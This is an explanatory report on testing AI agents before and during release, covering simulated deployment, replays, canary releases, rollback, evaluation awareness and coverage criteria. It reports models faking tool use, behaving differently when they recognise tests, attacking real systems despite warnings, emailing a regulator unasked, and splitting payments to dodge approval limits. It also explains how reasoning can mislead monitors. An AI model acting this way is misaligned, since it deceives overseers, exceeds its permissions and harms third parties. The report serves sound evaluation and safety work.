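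The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying information and included only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about what a tool returned. Another model graded the simulated replies, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After the release, the same model graded real replies in the same way.

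The simulation forecasts were good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent), while one of OpenAI's usual safety tests, which uses prompts that have made models misbehave before, did so in seven (54 per cent). Simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about one time in 32.

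Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. The prompts produced no failures of this kind in any of the models, so they did not indicate that the failure rate would change. In real use, the rate rose almost 18-fold with one release, from 0.1 to 2 in 100,000 replies.

Forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But even a crude forecast would get much of the pattern right, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more common than others in every release. GPT-5.4, for example, produced disallowed sexual content in 110 of every 100,000 replies and unsafe replies about self-harm in about four. For that model, the correlation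 calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous release's rates.

The researchers had predicted that simulation would beat that simple forecast, and overall it did not:

| Kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 | Simulation closer than the previous release's rate |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 11 |
| The 11 whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 |
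| The 9 whose rate changed less | 3 |

OpenAI emphasises the categories that changed most, since they matter most to a decision about release. However, those categories can only be identified afterwards, and selecting them biases the comparison against a forecast of "no change". A developer could use both methods, starting from the previous rate and investigating when the predicted change is large.

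The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts is also a slight weakness. The researchers registered a first set before the release, then improved the method and registered new forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

### Why the largest forecasts went wrong

The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous release's rate was 11, so the simulation predicted a steep fall, but the behaviour became about three times as common.

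The method did better at discovering this behaviour than at forecasting it. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search the researchers later ran over simulated replies from that model found it. They knew of no other new kind of misalignment in those releases, so the evidence for discovery is a single success on a fairly common fault.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations it had already had with real users. The users and the model were the same as in service, so any remaining difference had to come from the test environment. They then compared those results with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from the previous release, which isolated the effect of changes in what users asked.

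The largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that served real users, and they have since corrected it. A shop that replays old complaints should therefore run the candidate on the same model service and harness its customers will use.

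The incumbent should also be tested first on its own past conversations. If the replay doesn't reproduce the incumbent's known error rate, there is little reason to trust its results for the candidate. Recent conversations are likely to work best, although the researchers concluded this only after using a longer period.

Replay cannot find very rare faults. OpenAI puts the limit for its experiments at about one message in 200,000. If the candidate correctly handles all 10,000 of a shop's past complaints, the shop can rule out only error rates above about 3 in 10,000. A shop without enough conversations of its own could use public ones. When the researchers did this with conversations from 2023 and 2024, their average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That may be accurate enough to show which faults are common.

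### Simulating tools in a replay

Most of those experiments used chat conversations. An agent's next step may be a tool call, and the shop can't let an agent issue real refunds during a replay. Williams and colleagues tested a way around this using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's programming agent. GPT-5.5 took over sessions that GPT-5.4 had begun, and another model simulated the tools' replies.

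The researchers gave the model that imitated the tools four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical reply, including any failure;
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of calls and replies from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

They then showed another model a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. Simulated endings produced without this help passed as real 11.6 per cent of the time. Those produced with all four kinds of help passed 49.5 per cent of the time, almost the 50 per cent expected if the model could not tell the two apart.

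That is a large improvement, but a language model imitating any tool can still give a convincing reply that is wrong. More useful evidence comes from a run in which GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with simulated tools and misbehaved at rates close to those in real internal use. Simulated tools reduce the problem of the candidate diverging from the original session but don't remove it, because the original session helps least when the candidate takes a very different route.

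OpenAI now uses such simulations in its releases. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. As with simulated customers, the comparison could mislead if the simulation's errors favour one model. After the release, OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers.

Another advantage of real conversations is that they look less like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify conversations that came from tests, it classified 5.4 per cent of real ones and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. The figure was at least 98.9 per cent for traditional tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. In their written reasoning, models considered how someone might be checking them in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, compared with 62 to 76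 per cent of runs in two groups of alignment tests.

### Actions that a person approves

In approval mode, the agent proposes an action and a staff member decides whether it goes ahead. An approved action has real effects, so if the agent asks the customer a question, the customer's next message answers it.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech introduced a support agent this way. T-Tech first recorded its staff at work, usually for at least a week, and trained a small model to predict their next action. The model then worked alongside them. It opened pages and filled in forms by itself, but needed approval to send a message or end a session.

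Staff accepted 92 per cent of proposed transfers to a colleague and 87 per cent of proposed clicks, but only 51 per cent of proposed messages. A single average would have hidden this difference. For the refund agent, the difference suggests that the shop should track refunds and emails separately and may be able to stop requiring approval for one long before the other.

A rejection doesn't always mean the agent was wrong. The researchers examined 9,370 rejections from four days and estimated that 37 per cent came from personal preference or concerned optional steps. An approval isn't proof that the agent was right either, since a busy employee may accept whatever appears on the screen. The shop could measure how often this happens by mixing in a few proposals it knows are wrong and having the harness block any that employees approve.

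T-Tech used the decisions to train a second model, a critic, which estimates whether staff would accept an action. The agent acts alone only when the critic's score is above a threshold. The company chooses that threshold so that staff would accept a set share of the actions that pass, for example 90 per cent. Over a whole session this is a weaker standard than it seems. If a session needs five such actions and they are independent, the chance that staff would accept all five is

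$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

For this reason, T-Tech added an intermediate step in which the agent could send messages on its own, but a person checked the whole session before closing it. Borovkov and colleagues report that removing this check cut staff time from 188 to 150 seconds per customer, with no significant change in quality.

In a live comparison with about 15,000 customers in each group, staff spent an average of 139 seconds per customer with the agent and 227 without it. Quality again did not differ significantly. The agent completed 45 per cent of sessions without help, but T-Tech also counts a session as complete if the customer stops replying, so the figure may include people who gave up. If results worsen for one type of request, the system returns to approval mode for that type and collects new decisions from staff.

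A person who corrects the agent, like a safety driver in a test car, prevents harm but also hides what the agent would have done next. Testers can see what the agent does without correction only in a canary release.

### How to run a canary release

The shop has to decide how many customers the candidate will serve. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting new versions on 1 to 5 per cent of traffic, while *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives 10 per cent as an example. A smaller share limits the harm but also slows down the learning. Take a shop with 2,000 complaints a day and a candidate that pays 1 refund in 100 twice:

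| Share of complaints | Cases in a week | Expected duplicate refunds | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 140 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 5% | 700 | 7 | 0.1% |

At 1 per cent, the shop would need about 15 days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one duplicate. It also has to check for duplicates, because a customer who receives £80 instead of £40 may not complain. The shop should assign customers at random to the new version or the incumbent and run both at the same time, so that a Christmas rush affects them equally.

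A canary can limit what an agent does as well as how many customers it serves. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, lists limits on tools, the number of tool calls, the data an agent can reach, and its running time. The refund agent might start with orders under £50 and no permission to send emails. Lonkar considers splitting traffic sufficient for an agent that only reads and summarises, but suggests shadow or approval mode for one that changes records. The paper contains no trial with a real agent, so these are design recommendations.

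The shop also needs a rule for when to stop the canary, and someone with the authority to apply it at any hour. Some events, such as a duplicate refund or an email that reveals another customer's address, should end the canary the first time they happen. The harness can enforce this automatically.

A team that tests the difference between two agents' success rates every day, and stops the first time it is significant at the 5 per cent level, will raise too many false alarms. With ten equally spaced checks, the team will find a significant difference between two equally good agents about 19 per cent of the time. It can avoid this by setting one date for the comparison in advance or using a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

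Lonkar adds that the candidate must not change during the canary. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or saves new lessons in its memory is no longer the version that passed the earlier tests.

### What a rollback cannot restore

Rollback means switching back to the incumbent's model, prompt and tool settings, which may take seconds if the shop has prepared and rehearsed the change. Rollback can still fail. When Qin and colleagues introduced disturbances such as sensor noise after an upgrade, it returned their simulated robot arm to a safe working state only about 80 per cent of the time.

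A successful rollback restores the old agent but does not undo what the candidate did. The extra £40 is still in the customer's account, the email is still in an inbox, and a customer may be waiting for a refund that the candidate promised in the chat. The old agent may also read notes that the candidate wrote in customers' records and act on them. Engineers call repairs for such effects compensating actions, because they offset an effect without erasing it.

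| Effect | Compensating action | Control before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate refund | Ask the customer to return the money | A cap on total refunds per order |
| Email with another customer's address | Apologise to both customers | A short delay while a program checks the text |
| Promise of a refund that the rules forbid | Honour it or explain the mistake | Approval for messages that promise money |
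| Wrong note in a customer's record | Restore the earlier version | A saved copy of each record |

A cap limits the loss without preventing the mistake. If the harness stops all refunds once the candidate has paid out £500 in a day, and the shop checks the payments within two days, the candidate can misdirect at most

$$£500 \times 2 = £1{,}000$$

The cap has to cover the total refunded on each order as well as each payment, or the agent could split a large refund into small ones. An email has no amount of money to cap, and a single message can disclose an address, so a limit of 20 emails a day gives much weaker protection.

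A delay makes an action reversible for a while. If the harness holds each email for ten minutes, the shop can cancel it, but only if a person or a program checks it within that time. The delay won't stop an email with a fault that takes two days to discover.

Approval prevents more mistakes but takes up staff time, so the shop should reserve it for actions that are hard to undo. Huo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which actions need review beforehand, which need it afterwards, and which need none. The shop might let the agent read orders freely and issue refunds below £50, which staff would review at the end of the day. It might require approval for larger refunds and for any email that mentions a legal claim.

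These controls also change the loop the agent works in. If the harness holds a refund for an hour and the order doesn't show it, the agent may treat the refund as failed and request another. So the order record has to show the refund as pending, and the shop has to test the agent with the delay, the cap and the approval step in place before the canary begins.

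## What happens when the system under test can recognise the test?

Staged testing relies on a system behaving the same way in a test as in service. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during the official emissions test, in which a car stands on a dynamometer while its wheels follow a fixed pattern of speeds. The engine software checked for signs of the test, such as a steering wheel that never turned, and ran the full emissions controls only when it found them. On the road, the same engine emitted far more nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases.

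Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars with portable measuring equipment. On the road, they recorded up to 35 times the emissions that US rules allowed. A better dynamometer would not have exposed the difference, because the software would have produced the same clean result in any laboratory test it recognised. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the law. In 2016 the European Commission added on-road measurement to the approval process for new light vehicles.

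A simple cruise controller could not recognise a test, because it receives only speeds, and a good simulated hill produces the same speeds as a real one. An agent reads whole conversations, which can contain many clues that it is being tested, such as a customer called Test User, an order numbered 12345, or a payment system that always responds immediately.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to detect emissions tests, so investigators could find it and the company could remove it. An AI model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone programming it to, which leaves no line of code to delete. Its response to a suspected test also isn't fixed, and it may become more careful, become less careful, or carry on as before.

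### How to measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that someone is testing it. Researchers measure it in several ways:

| Measure | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted mentions | Search the model's reasoning and messages for remarks about a test | A model may recognise a test without mentioning it |
| Sorting | Show the model transcripts and ask which came from tests | The question may never have occurred to the model during the task |
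| Internal signals | Look for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that differs between tests and real use | The pattern may reflect something else, such as writing style |

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted mentions as a lower bound on awareness and sorting as closer to an upper bound. The gap between them can be wide. Asking the model after a task doesn't close the gap, because the answer doesn't reveal whether the model had recognised the test while it was working (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026).

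Current models are good at telling test transcripts from real ones. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

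These scores depend partly on which model wrote the transcript. In one comparison, all the models found real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most convincing, and authorship explained about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings of real transcripts. A shop that compares its agent's test conversations with real ones from a different model could therefore mistake a difference in style for a sign of testing.

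Internal signals require access to the model itself. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of short prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an evaluator. At each layer of processing, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, $a$. The researchers averaged the differences between the two lists in each pair:

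$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_i^{\text{real}} - a_i^{\text{test}}\right)$$

For a new prompt, they measured how far its numbers pointed in the direction of $v$. In all six open-weight models they examined, at least one layer separated benchmark questions from ordinary chats with a score above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used. Benchmark questions and chats also differ in style, so the signal may partly reflect style.

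At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. But when the researchers pushed the model's internal numbers towards the "test" side, models could become more likely to talk about being evaluated. The signal can therefore influence what a model writes, but a tester who reads only the text will not see how strong it is.

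### Which clues give a test away?

AISI separated suspicion of a test caused by the task from suspicion caused by the setting. In Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), four models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they had chances to sabotage safety research. The tests ran on a modified version of Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the tools' replies to the model under test.

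The researchers found no sabotage, but that result is less reassuring if the models suspected they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that possibility in 36.3 per cent of cases when it could reason before answering, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

To isolate the effect of the surroundings, the researchers reran in the simulation coding tasks that AISI staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When models had to pick the test from two transcripts, the best was right only 62 per cent of the time and most did worse than chance. The models were much better at recognising a test when the scenario included an opportunity for sabotage. Their explanations often mentioned how sensitive the situation was and how much was at stake.

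A shop can remove clues in the test environment by giving its invented customers ordinary names and its mocked tools realistic delays. It has less control over clues in the task itself. If a £150 claim arrives when no manager is available and the agent happens to find the password to a second payment account, the situation looks staged however realistic the software is. Souly and colleagues note that this matters less if the same situations arise in deployment, since the model would be just as likely to take them for a test there. Results are hardest to interpret for dangerous situations that almost never occur outside tests.

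Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's surroundings more convincing by spending more computing power on each of the auditor's messages. The auditor drafts four versions, and a copy of the model under test criticises each one. After two rounds of revision, another copy compares the drafts in pairs, and the one that seems most like real use goes into the test. The researchers then had the model compare complete audits with real transcripts:

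| Model under test | Audit judged more realistic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even after the improvement, Opus 4.8 picked out the audit in 93 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The more realistic audits also drifted away from the behaviour they were supposed to test, because a realistic conversation rarely leads straight to a dramatic choice.

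The changes led three of the four models to do more that worried the graders, and GPT-5.5 to do less. Many of GPT-5.5's worst results in the original audits were drastic actions that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. These actions followed a blunt set-up in which the model found evidence of wrongdoing and had nobody to contact. The realistic audits never created that situation.

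### When suspicion makes a model more careful

Suppose the refund agent splits a £150 claim into two payments, to avoid the approval limit, in 10 per cent of the cases that it takes to be real. In the sandbox, it suspects a test in 60 per cent of runs. If $r_s$ is its failure rate when it suspects a test and $r_n$ its rate when it doesn't, the tester measures

$$0.6\,r_s + 0.4\,r_n$$

| If suspicion makes the agent | Failure rate when it suspects a test | Rate in the sandbox | Rate in service, if it never suspects a test |
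|---|---|---|---|
| More careful | 2% | 5.2% | 10% |
| Less careful | 30% | 22% | 10% |

The sandbox rate is about half the true rate in the first case and more than double it in the second. Running more tests would not correct either error.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) reports signs of the first effect in robots. The benchmark has 11 laboratory and household tasks in which something in the scene makes an ordinary instruction dangerous. For example, an operator asks for a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which produce chlorine gas when mixed. Among runs with visible reasoning, all three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others.

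That difference does not prove that suspicion made the model safer. Models voiced suspicion in 19 per cent of runs that required a single answer, but in only 6 per cent of runs with a feedback loop. Single answers were also much safer in general. DeepSeek took the dangerous action in 2 per cent of runs when it only had to say what a robot should do, and in 80 per cent when it controlled a simulated arm. The runs with suspicion may look safer partly because more of them required only a single answer.

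Suspecting a test did not always lead to safer behaviour either. In one run of the buffer task, DeepSeek noted that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the right answer. It then reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and mixed the chemicals. Alt found no systematic influence of evaluation awareness on the outcomes.

The difference between what a model advises and what it does is a separate problem from test awareness, and was much larger in this benchmark. Across the six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent with the simulated arm. All of the measurable increase came from the three open-weight models. This is a reason not to rely on a text scenario that asks what the refund agent would do, even if the agent does not recognise it as a test.

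Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested provide better evidence that this awareness affects its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal numbers to suppress its remarks about being tested, and that in some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave in situations designed to tempt it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes similar results from tests of covert behaviour, in which reasoning about the evaluation reduced covert actions and removing that reasoning could increase them.

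*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), however, cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which a model's remarks about being tested had only a limited influence on its behaviour. A tester therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to measure the effect for each agent and type of task.

### When nothing seems real

The opposite error occurs when a model concludes that its actions have no consequences. During the cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of those incidents examined whether that belief explained the model's behaviour.

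The researchers restarted the recorded sessions partway through, edited the evidence the model saw, and let it continue. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original session, it had sometimes reasoned that its next step would work whether or not the surroundings were real. Its stated belief about its surroundings looks more like a justification for the attack than the cause of it.

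Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, responded to different clues. It already recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it.

| Change to the recorded session | Runs in which Opus 4.7 still accessed the company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
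| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Making the test more realistic had almost no effect on Opus 4.7's behaviour, but a clear prohibition stopped it. The shop should therefore test both whether its agent obeys explicit limits and whether the sandbox is convincing.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents, in which a model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into another organisation's system, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs respectively, and they acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated.

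As Anthropic points out, the models were right that they were in a simulation, and this makes the result hard to interpret. A model that attacks an imaginary company after correctly identifying the simulation may or may not attack a real one. The auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. But Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

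*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's own investigation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, November 2026), distinguishes two kinds of awareness that can occur in the same run. "Simulation awareness" is a model's recognition that its surroundings are artificial, which may make a test overstate harmful behaviour. "Evaluation awareness" is its recognition that the purpose is to check its conduct, which may make a test understate such behaviour.

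They placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | Järviniemi and colleagues: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The two columns count different things. In Anthropic's test, for example, creating a fake identity was enough to count as severe harm. Mythos 5 was the worst in both, but the newer models' rates depend so much on the test that neither column can be used to estimate how they behave once deployed.

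The newer Anthropic models did better than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say with confidence whether they are better aligned or better at recognising this kind of test. Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 per cent of runs, but it stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attempts may not show what it would do if it believed the results were real.

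Asking a model about its situation did not reliably reveal how it would act. The researchers restarted the original AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 was targeting a software maintainer, in a simulation. They added up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person or had no part in the exercise. When asked separately, the model increasingly agreed that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

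Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model labels the situation as unreal, because models also do this in deployment. They cite a rate of 0.76 per cent in OpenAI's internal use. If the refund agent did so at the same rate in a shop with 2,000 complaints a day, it would mislabel about 15 real customers a day as simulated, and its decisions in those cases would involve real money.

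### More realistic tests

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that its customers are real, but this doesn't work well. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given such a statement still put the probability that they were being tested at 15 to 55 per cent, and the wording of the prompts could override the statement. Such a statement is also false during a test, and developers who use it often may teach later models to distrust it.

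Another approach is to run the agent in its real harness. Petri's auditor normally invents the system prompt and tool descriptions, which can look odd. Ahlqvist and colleagues instead put the model inside a real programming harness, such as Claude Code. Sonnet 4.6 judged the audit more realistic than a real transcript in 21 per cent of pairs, up from 9 per cent. The rate rose from 2 to 3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and from 0.1 to 3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Combining the harness with the revised messages worked better than either alone. The shop gets this benefit if it tests with its production harness, but an artificial customer or a contrived task can still reveal the test.

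Real conversations are harder to recognise as tests than conversations with a simulated customer. A model classified OpenAI's replayed chats as tests about as rarely as it did live ones. But a replay contains only what customers have already written, so it may never reach the situation the shop is worried about. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), an auditor starts from a real programming session and steers it towards a chosen temptation for up to three exchanges. In one scenario, the agent's own password fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file.

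Lim and Neo had a judge compare these sessions with other real ones. It preferred the steered sessions 42 per cent of the time, the untouched originals 43 per cent, and audits invented from scratch 29 per cent. In 900 steered sessions, no model said outright that it was being tested, and five voiced some uncertainty. The shop could do the same by continuing a real complaint about a £150 order in the sandbox, with no manager available.

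The realism comparison used only ten original sessions, and the models under test were not the judges, so a more perceptive agent might notice what the judge missed. The count of five includes only suspicions the models stated. The earlier part of a conversation can also contain clues. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite up to nine of the last messages in a real transcript, the ratings still depended on which model had produced the original.

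Besides missing very rare failures, replays reveal little about new abilities, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. If the shop gives its agent a new tool for issuing store credit, no past conversation will show how the agent uses it. The companies that run the services also own the best replay data, so it is hard for outsiders to check their results.

### Unannounced checks in service

Volkswagen's software did not recognise road measurements as a test because the car really was in use. The closest equivalent for an agent is to check its ordinary work without telling it which cases someone will examine. The shop can take a random sample of refunds each week and compare the payment records with its rules. Staff can also order kettles through ordinary accounts and complain about them. If the orders, messages and payments are all real, the agent has few clues that it is being tested.

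The shop should base these checks on what the agent did, because its explanation may mislead a reviewer. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the incident in which Mythos 5 published a harmful software package. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and kept the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about half. For the refund agent, two payments of £75 on one order are evidence of a split claim, whatever reason the agent gives.

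Checks in service can only begin once the agent can do harm. Volkswagen's cars had been on sale for years before anyone measured them properly on the road. A random sample of the agent's work will also contain few of the rare situations that matter most, and if staff create those situations on purpose, the task will again contain clues that it is a test.

A bad result in service doesn't prove that the agent recognised the earlier tests. Some diesel cars without Volkswagen's software also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, where conditions were milder. Similarly, an agent may do worse in service because real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones.

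To find out whether awareness is responsible, the shop can change only the clues, much as in a back-to-back test. It could run the same £150 claim several hundred times with an obviously invented customer and several hundred times with realistic details. If the agent splits the payment much more often in one version than in the other, the sandbox failure rate is not a safe estimate of the failure rate in service. If the rates match, the shop has ruled out an effect of those particular clues but not of awareness itself, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

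## Can agents face release criteria as strict as those for brakes and flight controls?

A shop can set release criteria for its refund agent that cover the same things as a cruise controller's: requirements, test coverage, reliability, when to retest and who signs off on the release. The harness is ordinary software and can meet strict versions of all of these, but the model can't, because nobody can trace its behaviour to a design and its test results may depend on whether it detects that it is being tested.

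### Rules that a program can check

Checking the rule "never refund more than the customer paid" only requires comparing two numbers. The harness can do this before every refund, and engineers can review and test the few lines of code as thoroughly as they would a brake controller's code.

No program can check "treat the customer fairly" so directly. Huo and colleagues point out that several replies to the same request may be equally acceptable, and that acceptability can depend on who is asking. The shop can still test some consequences of the rule. If it sends the agent the same complaint twice and changes only the customer's name, the agent should make the same decision both times. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two results without knowing the right answer for either. This test would expose an agent that refunds some groups less readily,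 but not one that treats everybody badly. People have to look for that fault by reading conversations and judging them against written criteria.

Many of the shop's rules fall between these two. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) turned written instructions for agents into requirements of the form "When (condition), the agent shall (action)". One of the refund agent's rules would become "When a refund request times out, the agent shall check the payment record before trying again." A tester then knows which situation to create and which action to look for.

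Tan and colleagues used a language model to draft the requirements and had people correct them. Another model then labelled whether each run had triggered a requirement and whether the agent had met it. Its labels matched human ones 82 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to find instructions the agent often ignores, but not to show that an agent breaks a rule less than 1 per cent of the time.

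### What could replace code coverage?

Code coverage works because a program contains a finite list of statements and decisions, and a tool can count the ones that the tests have reached. A model has no comparable list. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has had enough tests, so developers rely on their own judgement. Researchers have tried counting several different things:

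| What the tests should reach | What full coverage would still miss |
|---|---|
| Lines and decisions in the harness | A bad choice by the model |
| Tools, and transfers between agents | A tool that fails only with unusual inputs |
| Written instructions | A situation that no instruction mentions |
| Parts of the model's internal processing | Whether the resulting behaviour was right |

The harness is the easiest part to measure, and developers often test it poorly. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents, concentrating on the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a tool call and decides whether to run it. On average, the developers' tests reached 44 per cent of the lines and 41 per cent of the branches. Line coverage for individual agents ranged from 5 to 93 per cent. DO-178C requires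 tests to reach every statement even at level C.

Xiong and colleagues also planted small artificial faults in this code, and the tests caught only 34 per cent of them. Their own test generator found 122 bugs in the agents, 69 of which the developers had confirmed by publication. Yet it caught only 43 of 250 past bugs in the agents, so even much better tests miss many faults.

Tool coverage, the share of an agent's tools used in testing, is a weaker measure. *AgentAssay* (2026) notes that one trivial call to a tool counts as much as many varied ones. Three easy complaints could make the refund agent use all three of its tools, giving 100 per cent coverage even though no test included a timeout.

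Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, included forbidden actions in their measure of test coverage. They studied ten systems in which several agents share the work, including an airline customer service system where only one agent may change a passenger's seat. Their generated tests triggered 54 of the 75 permitted combinations of agent and tool. They also tried to get agents to use forbidden tools, and succeeded in 23 of 248 cases. Their criterion counts a restriction as tested only if the test produces evidence that something refused or blocked the forbidden call, so it isn't enough that the call never happened.

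Tan and colleagues applied their own measure to runs from an existing benchmark and found that the runs triggered only 39 to 46 per cent of the written requirements. An agent could therefore pass every task even though most of its instructions never applied.

Researchers have measured how many neurons a set of tests activates in small neural networks. *RACC* (2026) reports that this calculation becomes impractical for large language models and proposes measuring selected directions in the model's internal numbers instead. However, such a measure can only show that the tests were varied. A tester can read an unexercised statement in a cruise controller's code and work out what it does, but nobody can do this with an unexercised direction in a model.

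### How many clean runs are enough?

By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent. At that rate, an agent handling 100,000 tasks a day would fail 300 times a day. To support a limit of one failure a day, the tester would need 300,000 runs without a failure.

A single success rate can also hide how consistent an agent is. If an agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times out of eight is

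$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

Suppose another agent always handles 95 of the shop's 100 kinds of complaint correctly and always fails on the other five. Its average is the same, but its chance of handling a randomly chosen complaint correctly eight times in a row is still 95 per cent. The shop could identify the five kinds it fails on and send those complaints to staff, whereas the first agent may fail on any complaint. To tell such agents apart, testers should repeat each case several times and report both the average success rate and the rate of repeated success.

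When a failure is too rare to measure by testing, aircraft makers rely on evidence about the design. The shop can do the same for the refund limit in the harness by reading the code and testing every decision in it, but it has little evidence about the model's choices besides test results.

### Attackers choose the inputs

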